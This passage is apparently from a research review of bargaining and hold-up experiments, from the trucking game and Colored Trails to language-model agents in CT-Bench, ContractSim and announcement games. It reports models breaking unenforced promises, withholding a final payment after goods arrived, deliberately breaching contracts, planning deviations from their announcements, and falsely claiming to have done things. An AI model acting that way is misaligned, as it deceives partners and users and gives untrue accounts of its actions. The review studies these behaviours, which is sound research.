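The other difference is compensation. In Powell's models, the side about to grow stronger wants to avoid a fight and can offer the other side a larger share of today's income. Bargaining is certain to break down when the shift in power exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is the total available minus the sum of what each side could secure on its own.

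In the board game, the two blue covers raise what P-Red can secure alone from 0 to 80 points. This 80-point shift is smaller than the surplus before the covers, which is 140 − 0 − 0 = 140, so Powell's condition gives no reason for the deal to fail if the players can divide the points freely. They could both be satisfied if P-Red took 80 or more and P-Blue kept the rest, up to 60. Under Pay-for-Partner, the deal fails because P-Blue has no way to give P-Red the extra points.

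### How much the argument depends on its assumptions

P-Red gains so little by refusing that a modest concern for P-Blue would change its mind. Suppose P-Red values each of P-Blue's points at a fraction w of its own. When P-Blue asks for the cover for its fifth move, helping is worth 70 + 70w to P-Red and refusing is worth 75, so P-Red helps if w is more than 1/14, or about 0.07. At the fourth move, P-Red still has two chips to save, so refusing is worth 80 and it helps only if w is more than 1/7, or about 0.14.

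A player with w = 0.1 would pay for the last move, but the game never gets that far because the player refuses the cover that comes before that move. So a player that seems willing to help when one chip is at stake may still abandon the agreement earlier.

Saponara and colleagues' centipede experiments show how much language models vary in their willingness to pass. They tested eight models without letting them reason before answering. In the version where passing at the sixth turn splits the sum equally, GPT-5.1 always passed, even at the sixth turn, when taking would have given it 75% instead of 50%. No later moves remained at that point, so a failure to reason backwards cannot explain that choice. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took the money from the third turn onwards.

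The researchers also gave the models profiles based on how much weight real people had placed on others' payoffs. More generous profiles made the models less likely to take at nearly every turn. The exception was the sixth turn of the version that ends with nothing for either player, where taking is better for both.

Choices that fit the theory are not always evidence of foresight. GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B took the money at most turns, as backward induction recommends, but both succeeded less than 23% of the time on a test of whether they understood the game. P-Red hardly needs foresight anyway, because at the last move it only has to see that giving up a chip brings nothing back.

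Foresight matters more for a player deciding whether to put something at risk, such as the supplier. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), seller agents with no contract never invested, as the theory predicts. In an earlier experiment with people, sellers invested in 22 of 53 pairs.

The argument also assumes that P-Red loses nothing by breaking its word. If P-Red minded breaking its word more than losing 5 points, it would pay for the last move. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in games where each player announces an action and then chooses in private. The models did something other than what they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with two possible actions, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by doing so.

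The researchers in that experiment assigned the announcements to the models. An agent might be more reluctant to break a promise it had negotiated. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Lie* that the same model could be perfectly honest in one repeated game and break almost every announcement in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk. No single level of reluctance to break a promise would fit these results, so P-Blue cannot safely infer how P-Red will behave at the bottleneck from its behavior elsewhere.

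Finally, the players meet only once. If they expected to play again, P-Red could lose far more than 5 points in later games by refusing now. Whether P-Red will need P-Blue again matters more than the length of the game. On the example board, P-Red knows after its second move that it won't, because the rest of its route is red.

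## What do people do in games with a shared bottleneck?

People in experiments often help each other where backward induction predicts that they will refuse. Around 1960, psychologists began to study how people share a bottleneck, using a game about two trucking companies. Computer scientists later built Colored Trails, the board game that CT-Bench descends from.

### The trucking game

In 1960 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss asked pairs of women to imagine that they owned two trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016) gives the rules. Each player started with $4 and earned 60 cents each time her truck reached the other side of the map, minus 1 cent per second of the trip. The quickest road had a stretch wide enough for only one truck, so if the trucks met there, one had to back up. A player could take a long, winding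 road instead, but she lost 10 cents on that trip, so it must have taken about 70 seconds. According to PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023), this series of experiments had nine conditions, and the participants were clerical workers at the Bell Telephone Laboratories.

Suppose the main road takes 20 seconds when it is clear, and a truck that gives way takes 10 seconds longer. The player who goes first then earns 40 cents and the one who gives way earns 30, and they can take turns going first. If both use the long road, each loses 10 cents. A standoff on the narrow stretch costs the pair 2 cents a second, and after 40 seconds neither can make a profit on that trip.

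Deutsch and Krauss then gave some players a gate on the main road. A player with a gate could close it to make the other truck back up, then reopen it and drive through herself. In one condition neither player had a gate, in another only Acme had one, and in the third both did.

| Gates | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | Both players made a profit |
| Acme only | Both players lost money, Acme less than Bolt |
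| Both players | Both players lost more than with one gate |

Players without gates soon learned to share the road. When both players had gates, they got into standoffs almost immediately. When only Acme had a gate, Acme surprisingly earned less than with no gate. One likely reason is that Bolt could still block the narrow stretch with her truck. Acme could use the gate to turn Bolt back, but couldn't get through while Bolt was in the way.

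The abstract of *The Face of Bargaining* reports the same ranking for a two-person bargaining game. Players had the most difficulty agreeing when both could make threats and somewhat less when only one could. They maximised their payoffs only when neither could make threats.

### Objections to the trucking game

People may cooperate less when their losses are only points in a game. *The effects of reward structure and partner's cooperation upon strategy* reports that when Gallo had pairs play the trucking game in 1966, those playing for money cooperated more than those playing for imaginary points. The later study itself used a modified prisoner's dilemma and found a related effect in one of its two samples, where people reciprocated their partner's strategy only if they were playing for money. The size of the losses in the original trucking experiment is therefore a poor guide to what people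 would do with more at stake. Gallo's comparison is less informative about the ranking of the three gate conditions, because it tested different rewards, not different numbers of gates.

The original players were all women. Mack (1969), in *Personality, Payoff Information, and Behaviour in a Two-Person Bargaining Game*, ran a variant with 48 male and 48 female pairs of students, who each played 30 trials. He found no difference between the sexes, or between pairs who knew each other's payoffs in full and pairs who did not. He found signs that six personality traits, including emotional stability and cooperativeness, affected play, but he had screened 53 traits against several measures of behaviour, so some of these links may be due to chance.

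Open Textbooks for Hong Kong notes that in many cases, players with gates learned to deal with the conflict and earned more as the game went on. Their early losses may be partly due to the time two strangers need to work out a routine.

A closed gate is both a threat and an attack. If a player only warned that she would close her gate, she wouldn't delay anyone. The experiment shows what happened when players had gates, but it can't separate the effect of being able to threaten from the effect of carrying out the threat.

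The finding that holds up best against these objections is that controlling a shared route does not necessarily make a player richer. But Acme did not have full control. Bolt had a costly alternative road, and both players wanted to use the narrow stretch again on the next trip. Neither had to make a sacrifice first and then rely on the other to repay it.

### Why researchers built Colored Trails

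In *The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making* (2004), Grosz, Kraus and colleagues wanted to design computer agents that could work in groups with people. To do this, they needed to compare how people treat other people with how they treat computers, in a setting richer than the usual games of behavioural economics. They built Colored Trails, a model of group work in which a square stands for a task and a chip for the skill that task requires.

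The designer can decide whether agreements are enforceable. Standard theory predicts that nobody will exchange any chips if agreements are unenforceable, each player's score depends only on its own result, and the game has a limited length. The argument is similar to the one about the last favour in CT-Bench.

In the first experiments, four players shared a board of six by six squares with a single goal. They could discuss exchanges and send chips, but nothing bound them to an agreement, and the chips arrived only when the discussion was over. A player scored for reaching the goal or getting close to it, and for any chips left over. In some games, players also had a stake in each other's results:

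player's score = own result + s × average result of the other three.

On one board, every player needed at least one chip from someone else, and s was 0 or 0.1. On the other board, one player could finish alone, the other three each needed a chip that only this player could supply, and s was 0 or 0.9. With s at 0, the second board is an early version of one-sided dependence.

### How often self-sufficient players helped

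A total of 208 computer science students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel played 143 games. When s was 0 and players could not see each other's chips, an average of 2.41 players reached the goal. Theory predicts that the self-sufficient player will refuse every exchange and be the only one to reach it. In these games, 81% of self-sufficient players both sent and received chips, and only 11% took no part in any exchange.

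Grosz and colleagues regard even these two-way exchanges as benevolent, because the self-sufficient player risked sending chips and getting none back. But leftover chips raised a player's score, so a self-sufficient player could also profit by trading one chip for two. Self-sufficient players were more likely than dependent players to give chips away and receive nothing, which is clearer evidence of generosity. They were also less likely to trade in both directions, which fits the prediction that people who need less help exchange less.

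Overall, giving players a stake in each other's results increased the number who reached the goal. When players could see each other's chips, the average number who reached it rose from 2.44 to 3.30 on the board where everyone needed help, but only from 2.60 to 2.61 on the board with one self-sufficient player. Grosz and colleagues suspect that small numbers and players' mistakes explain the weak result on the second board.

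The researchers also asked students from the same courses to program agents for the game. These agents cooperated much less than the students who played it themselves. In the self-sufficient role, 81% of the agents made no exchanges, and none gave chips away for nothing. On the board with one self-sufficient player, groups of identical student-designed agents averaged 70 points, compared with 142 for people. Grosz and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' lack of helpfulness, because the agents also had a route-finding program and sent more messages than people did.

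They concluded that designers should build cooperative agents. When four of their own highly cooperative agents played together on this board, all four reached the goal and averaged 223 points. But these agents could be exploited. When three of them played with one student-designed agent, they averaged 169 points and the student-designed agent averaged 198. The cooperative agents were safer on the board where everyone needed help, averaging 193 points against the student-designed agent's 151.

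### An agent that judges its partner

A negotiating agent needs to judge whether its partner will keep a promise. In *Adapting to Agents' Personalities in Negotiation* (2005), Talman, Gal and colleagues described a partner by its cooperation (its willingness to share chips) and its reliability (how far it kept its agreements). A partner can score high on one and low on the other, for instance by agreeing to every exchange and then sending nothing. Their agent adjusted its behaviour to both traits.

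In *An Adaptive Agent for Negotiating with People in Different Cultures* (2011), Gal, Kraus and colleagues developed this design for games with people. Their agent recorded how often its partner offered more chips than it asked for and what share of the promised chips the partner delivered. The agent kept its first agreement in full with every partner. After that, it sent everything it had promised to partners with high reliability and nothing to those with low reliability.

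The agent's rules for a partner of medium reliability took account of whether each player needed the other's help. If an agreement would let a dependent partner finish alone, the agent held back just enough chips to keep the partner dependent. When the agent itself still needed help, it would agree to make its partner independent only if the partner had kept a promise before. P-Blue can't take this precaution on the example board, because it has to do its first favour before P-Red has had any chance to prove reliable.

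### Americans, Lebanese and a computer

Gal and colleagues recruited 209 students in the United States and Lebanon. Each student played one game against the agent, believing it was another person. Both players started eight steps from the goal on a seven-by-five board, with 24 chips each. A player earned 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 points for each leftover chip. A player who fell short lost 10 points for every square still to go.

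In each round, one player proposed an exchange and the other accepted or refused it. Both then chose what to send, and neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. They could send more or less than they had promised, or nothing. Each could then move one square. The game ended when either player reached the goal or went three rounds without moving.

The researchers used two boards that differed in who needed help. On the first, the players were codependent, each lacking three chips that the other could supply. On the second, an independent player could finish alone, while a dependent player needed chips from the independent one. People and the agent each played both roles on the second board, in 30 to 38 games per role in each country.

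The table shows the share of the promised benefit that each side delivered, then that side's average score. Each row gives the player's own role, so a person listed as independent faced a dependent agent.

| Role | People, Lebanon | Agent, Lebanon | People, US | Agent, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codependent | 96%; 180 | 96%; 160 | 64%; 146 | 59%; 161 |
| Independent | 94%; 206 | 99%; 198 | 78%; 185 | 59%; 202 |
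| Dependent | 87%; 154 | 99%; 120 | 51%; 104 | 72%; 151 |
| Average | 92%; 180 | 98%; 159 | 65%; 146 | 62%; 170 |

The percentages make more sense as shares of the promised gain, which is how Gal and colleagues describe them in their text, than as results of the printed formula. That formula divides the score a partner could reach with the chips it received by the score it could reach with all the chips it was promised. An independent partner can score 100 + 5 × 16 = 180 without receiving anything, so if a person promised it ten chips and sent none, the formula would still give 180/230, or 78%. The formula is therefore very unlikely to have produced the 51% for dependent people in the United States.

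### Who kept their promises?

In both countries, people delivered more of what they had promised when they were independent than when they were dependent. One might expect the opposite from the theory of hold-up, in which the player who needs no help has the least reason to keep its word. Gal and colleagues' tests compare people with the agent in each role, so the difference between roles is only suggestive.

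One possible reason is that a broken promise would do more harm in one case than in the other. The agent might lose the 100 points for reaching the goal if an independent person withheld a chip, but it usually lost only 5 points when a dependent person did. People who cared even a little about their partner would be more careful to keep a promise when the agent could lose 100 points.

Another possible explanation is the agent's rule of keeping its first agreement. A dependent person could exploit the agent by asking for all the chips she was missing at once and sending nothing back after she received them. She could then finish without further help.

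How fully people keep their promises is also a poor measure of how much they help. Independent people in Lebanon delivered 94% of what they promised the agent, compared with 78% in the United States, yet the dependent agent scored 120 points in Lebanon and 151 in the United States. This may be partly because independent people in Lebanon offered less. Their opening proposals would have left the agent with an average of 49 points, compared with 125 in the United States. Reaching the goal is worth 100 points by itself, so most of the Lebanese opening proposals would probably have left the agent short of it. Gal and colleagues suggest that Americans may have made more generous offers because they did not intend to keep them in full.

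### How the agent fared

Across both countries, the agent did about as well as people, scoring 165 points to their 162. It did better than people in all three roles in the United States and worse in all three in Lebanon. The agent rated people in Lebanon as highly reliable in every role and continued to keep almost all its promises. People who were dependent delivered less than it did, so they could take advantage of it.

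In the United States, the agent itself became an unreliable controlling player. When it was independent, it delivered only 59% of the promised benefit, and the dependent people who faced it averaged 104 points. Gal and colleagues give an example from each country in which a dependent person offered the agent two grey chips for three green ones, which would have let both players reach the goal. The agent accepted both offers, but it sent all three chips to the person in Lebanon and none to the person in the United States.

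People and the agent influenced each other, so the gap between the countries doesn't reflect people's reliability alone. Gal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between a person's reliability and the agent's. A person who broke one promise could lead the agent to break the next, which could in turn provoke the person. The agent's adjustments may therefore have widened a smaller initial difference between the two groups of students.

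Participants had no money at stake either, since each received a fixed sum, $20 in the United States and $15 in Lebanon, whatever their score. A student who kept a promise gave up only points, which may have made honesty easier. The fixed payment may also have made people careless about their partner's losses, as Gallo's result would suggest. The experiment cannot show which effect was larger.

### When the exchange is automatic

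Later experiments improved the agent and changed the rules. *Human–computer negotiation in a three player market setting* (Haim, Gal and colleagues, 2017) reports on a successor agent that used machine learning to predict how people in each culture would respond to offers and whether they would keep agreements. It outperformed people, which the earlier agent had done only in the United States.

Haim and colleagues then made broken promises impossible. In their version of Colored Trails, the game exchanges the chips automatically as soon as someone accepts an offer. A customer crosses the board to reach one of two service providers, and the customer and that provider each earn 150 points. The providers compete for the customer, and neither controls the only way to finish.

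More than 500 people in the United States, Israel and China took part. In the role of customer, agents that followed the equilibrium strategy scored higher than people in all three countries, partly because they proposed more deals that committed the customer to one provider and ruled out a contract with the other. Agents in the role of provider needed a modified strategy that allowed for irrational moves by people. These results are good evidence about bargaining over enforceable deals with two suppliers, but not about whether a single supplier would keep its word.

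### How these rules differ from a true bottleneck

The Colored Trails experiments show that people often help a player who depends on them, and that many keep promises that nothing enforces. They don't show what a person in P-Red's position would do after its second move.

The main difference from Pay-for-Partner is the order of delivery. In both Grosz and colleagues' game and Gal and colleagues' game, the two players' chips arrived together, so a player deciding whether to send its share did not yet know whether the other had done so. Under Pay-for-Partner, P-Red decides after learning that P-Blue has paid. This might make refusing harder for people who return favours, but it would make refusing easier for purely selfish players.

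Transferring a chip also ended the supplier's control, because the dependent player could then cross the square whenever it liked. In CT-Bench, however, P-Red keeps the chip until P-Blue reaches the red tile, so it can reverse its decision until then.

A dependent player in Colored Trails could also offer chips in exchange for help. In Gal and colleagues' game, even an independent partner scored 5 points for each extra chip, so it had a selfish reason to accept a good offer. This exchange is closer to direct trading in CT-Bench than to Pay-for-Partner.

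Gal and colleagues' players had several chances to negotiate. An independent player eight steps from the goal needed eight rounds of movement to reach it, and a player who broke an early promise could expect worse treatment in later rounds. Hoppe and Schmitz's hold-up experiment with people is closer to the problem in one respect, because the seller must bear its cost before the buyer decides how to respond.

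## Do language-model agents keep agreements that nothing enforces?

Language models differ widely in how often they keep promises that nothing enforces. In CT-Bench, under the same rules and instructions, one model delivered almost every cover it had promised and another delivered almost none. In a later experiment with newer models, one made most of its payments to a supplier but usually withheld the last one, after all the goods had arrived.

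### Kept and broken covers in CT-Bench

Wyse and colleagues had six models play Pay-for-Partner without contracts. Each model played all 80 boards against a copy of itself. The defection rate is the share of promised covers that players did not deliver when their partners called for them. The table gives this rate with its 95% confidence interval and the share of games in which both players reached the goal.

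| Model | Defection rate | Both players finished |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% ± 2 | 82% |
| LLaMA Maverick | 13% ± 6 | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% ± 6 | 43% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% ± 16 | 44% |
| LLaMA Scout | 53% ± 8 | 71% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% ± 4 | 26% |
| Reported mean | 32% ± 5 | 60% |

The simple average of the six defection rates is 37%, but the reported mean is 32%, so the reported mean must weight some models more heavily, perhaps because those models made promises in more games.

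When a player receives a request for a cover, its prompt lists its past agreements, so forgetting is unlikely to explain many refusals. The prompt also repeats the instruction to be selfish, which favours refusal once a player no longer needs its partner. Wyse and colleagues report no games without this instruction, so their rates can't separate a model's own inclination to break promises from its readiness to follow the prompt.

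A player can still finish the game after its partner breaks a promise. LLaMA Scout failed to deliver more than half of the covers it promised, yet both players finished in 71% of its games. A promise stays open after a refusal, so the player who was refused can ask again, and on some boards that player can take another route.

### Models that seldom help

A model can also have a fairly low defection rate and give little help. GPT-4.1 broke 23% of its promises, but both players finished in only 43% of its games. Its average scores are consistent with both players finishing on all 20 Independent boards and about 15 of the 20 Mutually Dependent ones, and P-Blue almost never finishing on the 40 Asymmetric boards. This is an estimate from the published averages, which Wyse and colleagues do not break down in this way. On an Asymmetric board, P-Red can score 70 alone. If it never promises to help,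 its refusal does not count as a defection.

Haiku 4.5 and LLaMA Maverick were much more helpful. Even if both players finished on every Independent and Mutually Dependent board, P-Blue must have finished on at least 26 of the 40 Asymmetric boards with Haiku 4.5 and at least 36 with Maverick. P-Red never beat its outside option in these games, so it gained nothing. Both models often helped despite an instruction not to.

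Maverick's help may not show good judgement. In the version of the game with direct trading, both LLaMA models made far more trades that brought them no benefit than the other models did, which Wyse and colleagues call overly pro-social behaviour. A model that gives chips away carelessly would also keep many of its promises.

### Refusals at the last tiles

Wyse and colleagues found that, without contracts, the player that controlled both tiles next to the goal had a defection rate of 30%. The theory predicts more refusals in this position than elsewhere, because the controlling player may have no further use for its partner. But the rate was about the same as the 32% for all covers, so it does not show that control makes refusal more likely.

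The bottleneck rate could hide a real effect of control, because a player can ask for a cover at the last tiles only if it gets that far. On the example board, P-Blue already needs a red cover for its fourth move, one step before the last tiles. If P-Red refuses every request, P-Blue never gets to ask for the fifth, and P-Red's refusals don't count towards the bottleneck rate. The controlling players who do count will therefore tend to be the more reliable ones.

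The two figures also overlap, because the overall rate includes the refusals at the bottleneck. It also includes refusals by players who had stopped needing help somewhere else on the board. Some controlling players may still have needed a cover themselves when their partner asked for one, which would have given them a reason to deliver.

A better test would change only whether the controlling player still needs help. Researchers could start each game when P-Blue asks for the cover it needs for its fifth move, with the same promises and record of past help. In one version, P-Red would have only red tiles and the goal left to enter. In the other, it would still have a blue tile ahead and be waiting for a blue cover it had been promised. If the same model refused more often in the first version, the difference would measure the effect of no longer needing its partner. CT-Bench's code is public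 and its settings are adjustable, so this would not be a large project.

### What happens when the partners differ

Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on the 20 Mutually Dependent boards, with each model moving first in turn. Each row below covers 20 games without contracts.

| P-Red, who moves first | P-Blue | Covers P-Red delivered | Covers P-Blue delivered | Average scores (P-Red, P-Blue) |
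|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Haiku 4.5 | 43 of 55 | 41 of 41 | 69.5, 60.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | 40 of 40 | 38 of 54 | 63.0, 70.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen-3-30B | 6 of 22 | 0 of 31 | 0.0, 8.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | GPT-4.1 | 6 of 102 | 34 of 43 | 51.5, 3.2 |

Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, which broke 28 of its 109 promises to Haiku 4.5. GPT-4.1 benefited from having a reliable partner, averaging about 70 points, nine more than against a copy of itself. Haiku 4.5 averaged 7 to 10 points less than against a copy of itself. Its loss was small because most of the broken promises did not leave it stranded. If each one had made it lose a game, its average would have fallen several times as far.

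The last row, where Qwen-3-30B stopped cooperating once it had used GPT-4.1's covers to finish, looks like the theory's worst case. At about 80 points per finish, Qwen-3-30B's average implies it reached the goal in roughly 13 of the 20 games. GPT-4.1's average is consistent with finishing one game with 65 points and losing the other 19.

The figure of 6 in 102 probably exaggerates the number of separate promises that Qwen-3-30B broke. GPT-4.1 lacked only two chips on each board, so it needed about 40 covers in all, but it made 102 requests. It probably asked again after refusals, with each request counted separately. A model that refuses would then build up more refusals than one that delivers at once. The conclusion does not depend on this, because Qwen-3-30B delivered only six of the roughly 40 covers GPT-4.1 needed, while GPT-4.1 delivered 34 of the roughly 40 that Qwen-3-30B needed.

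Qwen-3-30B's refusals were not very strategic. A selfish player should keep its promises for as long as it needs its partner, but Qwen-3-30B refused almost everyone at almost every point. When it played against a copy of itself, it refused so often that each player averaged 5.8 points, when both could have had 70. When it moved second against GPT-4.1, it delivered none of 31 covers and finished very few games. Its refusals helped it only when it received its own covers first.

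GPT-4.1 seems to have adjusted to its partner. It delivered between 70% and 79% of its promised covers in three of the pairings, but only 27% when it moved first against Qwen-3-30B. The players can see a history of recent events, so GPT-4.1 may have stopped helping a partner that had let it down. That pairing had only 22 requests, so the evidence for this is weak.

### How firm the CT-Bench results are

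Wyse and colleagues ran each board five times for GPT-4.1 and once for each of the other five models. GPT-4.1's results varied more than twice as much between boards as between repeated runs of the same board. In its games without contracts, the share in which both players finished changed by four percentage points when the number of runs per board rose from one to five. One run per board therefore looks adequate for GPT-4.1's averages over 80 boards, but nobody has checked this for the other models.

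Some refusals may also be mistakes. In a sample negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, P-Blue claimed it could reach the goal alone, although neither player could on that board. It also mistook the green goal tile for a red one, and P-Red offered it a red chip for a blue tile. The players corrected most of these errors as they talked. Their conversation was about a contract, not about honouring a cover, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals. Still, a player that wrongly believes it or its partner can finish alone may refuse a cover without trying to exploit anyone.

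All six models date from 2025 and are no longer among the strongest. The players met once, on a small board, with no third party. The results are good evidence that models given identical instructions can differ almost a hundredfold in how often they break promises, but much weaker evidence about how today's models would behave.

### Withholding the last payment

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested three more recent models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In their game, ContractSim, a customer wants regular deliveries of several dishes, and a caterer buys the ingredients and cooks them. A contract sets prices, quantities and a payment schedule. The two sides carry it out over 11 weeks that alternate between payment and production, and no court or program makes them comply.

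Each model took both roles under 180 contracts that the researchers had written. Its partner was a computer program that did exactly what the contract required until it detected a breach, then stopped dealing with the model. A model that breached the contract early would lose the rest of the trade. The researchers instructed the models only to maximise their own payoff.

The models broke at least one term against this cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and the role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, 90%, when it played the customer. It typically paid on schedule until all the goods had arrived, then withheld the final payment. By then the supplier had bought the ingredients, cooked and delivered, and the customer had nothing more to gain from the supplier. Of the recent language-model experiments described here, this one is closest to the problem on the example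 board.

GPT-5.6 Sol's record looks quite different when counted by payment instead of by game. Before any breach by its partner, it complied in 83% of its turns. A full schedule has six payment weeks, because the weeks alternate and a payment comes last, so one missed payment in six would give almost exactly this figure. The 90% is a share of games, so it is not comparable with Qwen-3-30B's 94% in CT-Bench, which is a share of individual covers.

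The missed payments still mattered to the supplier. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged a payoff of 366, compared with 344 for a customer program that complied. If withheld money accounts for the whole difference, the supplier lost about 22 of the 49 it would have made from a compliant customer. But regular payments limited its exposure to about one instalment, whereas P-Blue loses all 70 points if P-Red refuses the last cover.

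The same model broke a term in 29% of games as the supplier, compared with 90% as the customer. The customer has the last move, so the supplier always has another payment to look forward to. This gap is what one would expect if having the last move makes a model more likely to break its word. It is not a clean test, though, because the supplier also has to cope with changing prices and spoiled ingredients, and it loses income if it stops producing.

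Claude Opus 5 broke a term in 42% of its games as the supplier. In one of them, it delivered on schedule until the remaining payments would no longer cover the cost of its ingredients. It then deliberately breached the contract, reasoning that it would lose less money by giving up those payments than by doing the work. Gemini 3.6 Flash was the most reliable supplier, with breaches in 16% of games, and made the least money of the three models.

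These models hadn't made the agreements themselves, and they may be less likely to keep terms that someone else wrote. Their partner was a program with nothing at stake. ContractSim is therefore better evidence about what a model does when it would benefit from breaking an agreement than about whether it would betray a partner it had negotiated with.

### Unwilling or unable

An agent may fail to deliver because it chose not to or because it could not. Only a deliberate failure is defection in the sense that matters for hold-up. CT-Bench counts both kinds of failure, although its players should rarely run out of chips. In ContractSim, a supplier can intend to comply and still run out of ingredients.

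Sajja and colleagues used a language model to help sort the stated reasons for each breach. It classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the suppliers' as deliberate. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and it relies on the models' own accounts of their reasoning.

Evidence that does not depend on those accounts also suggests that the models did not break contracts because the terms were too hard. The researchers varied the chance that a party could satisfy the contract if it tried, from 55% to 95%, and the models broke contracts about as often throughout. A supplier program that always tried to comply failed in only 2.8% of games.

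Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. The share of games with a breach fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the prompts included an instruction not to break the contract first, or a statement that the models would deal with the same partner repeatedly. Because a sentence in a prompt cannot supply missing ingredients, the models must have been able to avoid most of the earlier breaches.

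The agents earned less when they were more honest. With both additions to the prompt, the customers' payoffs fell towards those of the compliant program, so they gave up roughly what they had been gaining by withholding payment. The suppliers' payoffs fell well below the program's, because they lost the profit from breaking contracts and were also worse than the program at running the business within the terms. Gemini 3.6 Flash still earned more than the compliant customer, but only because it continued to break some contracts.

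Models can also agree to terms that nobody could reliably meet. In a separate experiment, the three models negotiated catering contracts and reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts. Only 77% of those contracts gave two compliant parties at least a 95% chance of satisfying every term. Under the remaining contracts, a supplier doing its best might still let down a partner who relied on the agreement.

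In a more extreme case, the agent makes a promise it could never have kept. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot that offers to remind a user of something tomorrow, even though it will not run again until the user writes to it. They call this an empty commitment. It differs from a broken promise because the agent's set-up makes it impossible to keep from the start, so one can detect it by comparing the reply with the agent's tools, without waiting to see what happens.

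They gave 293 requests of this sort to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of their replies failed. Most of these replies promised something impossible, and the rest falsely claimed to have already done something. Human checks showed that the automatic labels flagged too many replies, but the failure rate is still at least 31.5% if every flagged reply that a person might have judged acceptable is left out. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model, failed in 4.4% of replies, though it judged its own answers.

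When the models had no way to act later, a short paragraph explaining that they could not act between messages cut the failure rate of the four smaller models from 45.9% to 25.0%. The paragraph made no difference when the models had a scheduling tool. In about 8% of the cases where a promise needed the tool, the model could have kept the promise but never made the necessary call. Neither inability nor self-interest explains these failures, because the model was able to make the call and had nothing to gain by not making it.

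None of this tests hold-up, because the user makes no sacrifice that the chatbot could exploit, but it shows why a raw count of undelivered promises can mislead. CT-Bench avoids the scheduling problem by asking the player whether it will pay each time a cover falls due. A deployed agent would often have to remember the promise and act on it without a reminder, so it might fail its partner more often for reasons other than self-interest.

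### Broken announcements

Other experiments test whether models do what they say they will do when no one has helped them first. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues tried every possible announcement in six games for three to five players. They asked one model at a time for its decision and only described the other players' announcements to it. The nine models they tested broke their assigned announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

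Across the six games, the models' actions differed from their announcements 56.6% of the time. If a model ignored its announcements completely, its actions would differ from them half the time in the three games with two possible actions and five times out of six in the three games with six, for an average of 66.7%. This benchmark follows from the design and does not appear in the paper, but GPT-5-mini matched it exactly, with 50% in each two-action game and 83% in each six-action game. The overall rate is lower than the benchmark, so the announcements had some influence on the models, but not much. The 56.6% rate does not mean that the models deceived someone for gain in more than half of the scenarios.

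Shi and colleagues classified broken announcements by whom they helped and harmed. In one game, at least one player must volunteer or everyone suffers a large loss. If two players announce that they will volunteer, one can withdraw and gain 1 while the other still prevents the loss. When models could gain by breaking an announcement without harming the group, they broke it 72.9% of the time.

In another game, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. If three players all contribute everything, each gets 7.5. If one secretly keeps its tokens, it gets 10 and the other two get 5 each. When the gain came at the group's expense, as it does here, the models took it 38.4% of the time. This figure is more relevant to hold-up, in which one side gains by making the other worse off. The difference from 72.9% may show some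 restraint, although the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games.

When they broke an announcement, most models usually gave explanations that showed little sign they had noticed. The researchers conclude that models more often pursue payoffs unreflectively than deceive deliberately. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model's failure to mention its announcement is weak evidence that the model overlooked it.

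The ranking of models also changes from one experiment to another. Qwen3-30B departed from its announcement in 29.4% of scenarios, the lowest rate of the nine models, and in the token game it always contributed what it had announced. A model of the same name and size had the highest defection rate in CT-Bench. The two experiments used different prompts and may have used different versions of the model. Qwen3-30B was also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five attempts at a scenario only 22% of the time. Whatever the reason for the difference, a low rate of broken announcements in one game would have predicted very poorly whether the model would pay for P-Blue's last move.

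### Planned deviations and changes of mind

An agent that breaks an agreement may have planned to do so from the start, or it may have intended to keep the agreement and changed its mind after receiving the benefit. The partner loses the same amount in both cases, but a planned breach may be easier to predict because it might show up in the agent's reasoning before the partner has committed anything.

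In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had groups of five agents play the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, they recorded each agent's private plan, a public announcement that the agent composed itself, and its final action. When all five agents were copies of one model, the most deceptive groups usually planned their deviations, and more than 90% of their broken announcements already differed from the private plan. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where only 4.5% of its broken announcements differed from its plan. There it seems to have changed its plan after seeing that others were willing to volunteer, and it did so more often as the rounds went on, from 10% of the time at first to between 33% and 38% by the fifth round.

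GPT-5.2's behaviour in that game more closely resembles that of a controlling player that becomes less cooperative once it no longer needs to cooperate. But when GPT-5.2 changed its plan, the other agents had only talked and had not yet given anything up. The models also reported these plans themselves, and their reports may not reflect what determined their choices. Nobody has yet asked CT-Bench players, as they promise a cover, whether they intend to deliver it.

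Dishonesty in these games could be harmless. In one game, five diners split a bill equally. Each gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one, but any one diner gains by switching to the expensive meal. Groups of GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick agents, tested separately, both broke about 97% to 98% of their announcements. The GPT-5.2 agents ended up ordering the expensive meal and earned 2 points each. The Llama agents announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, and earned almost 3 each.

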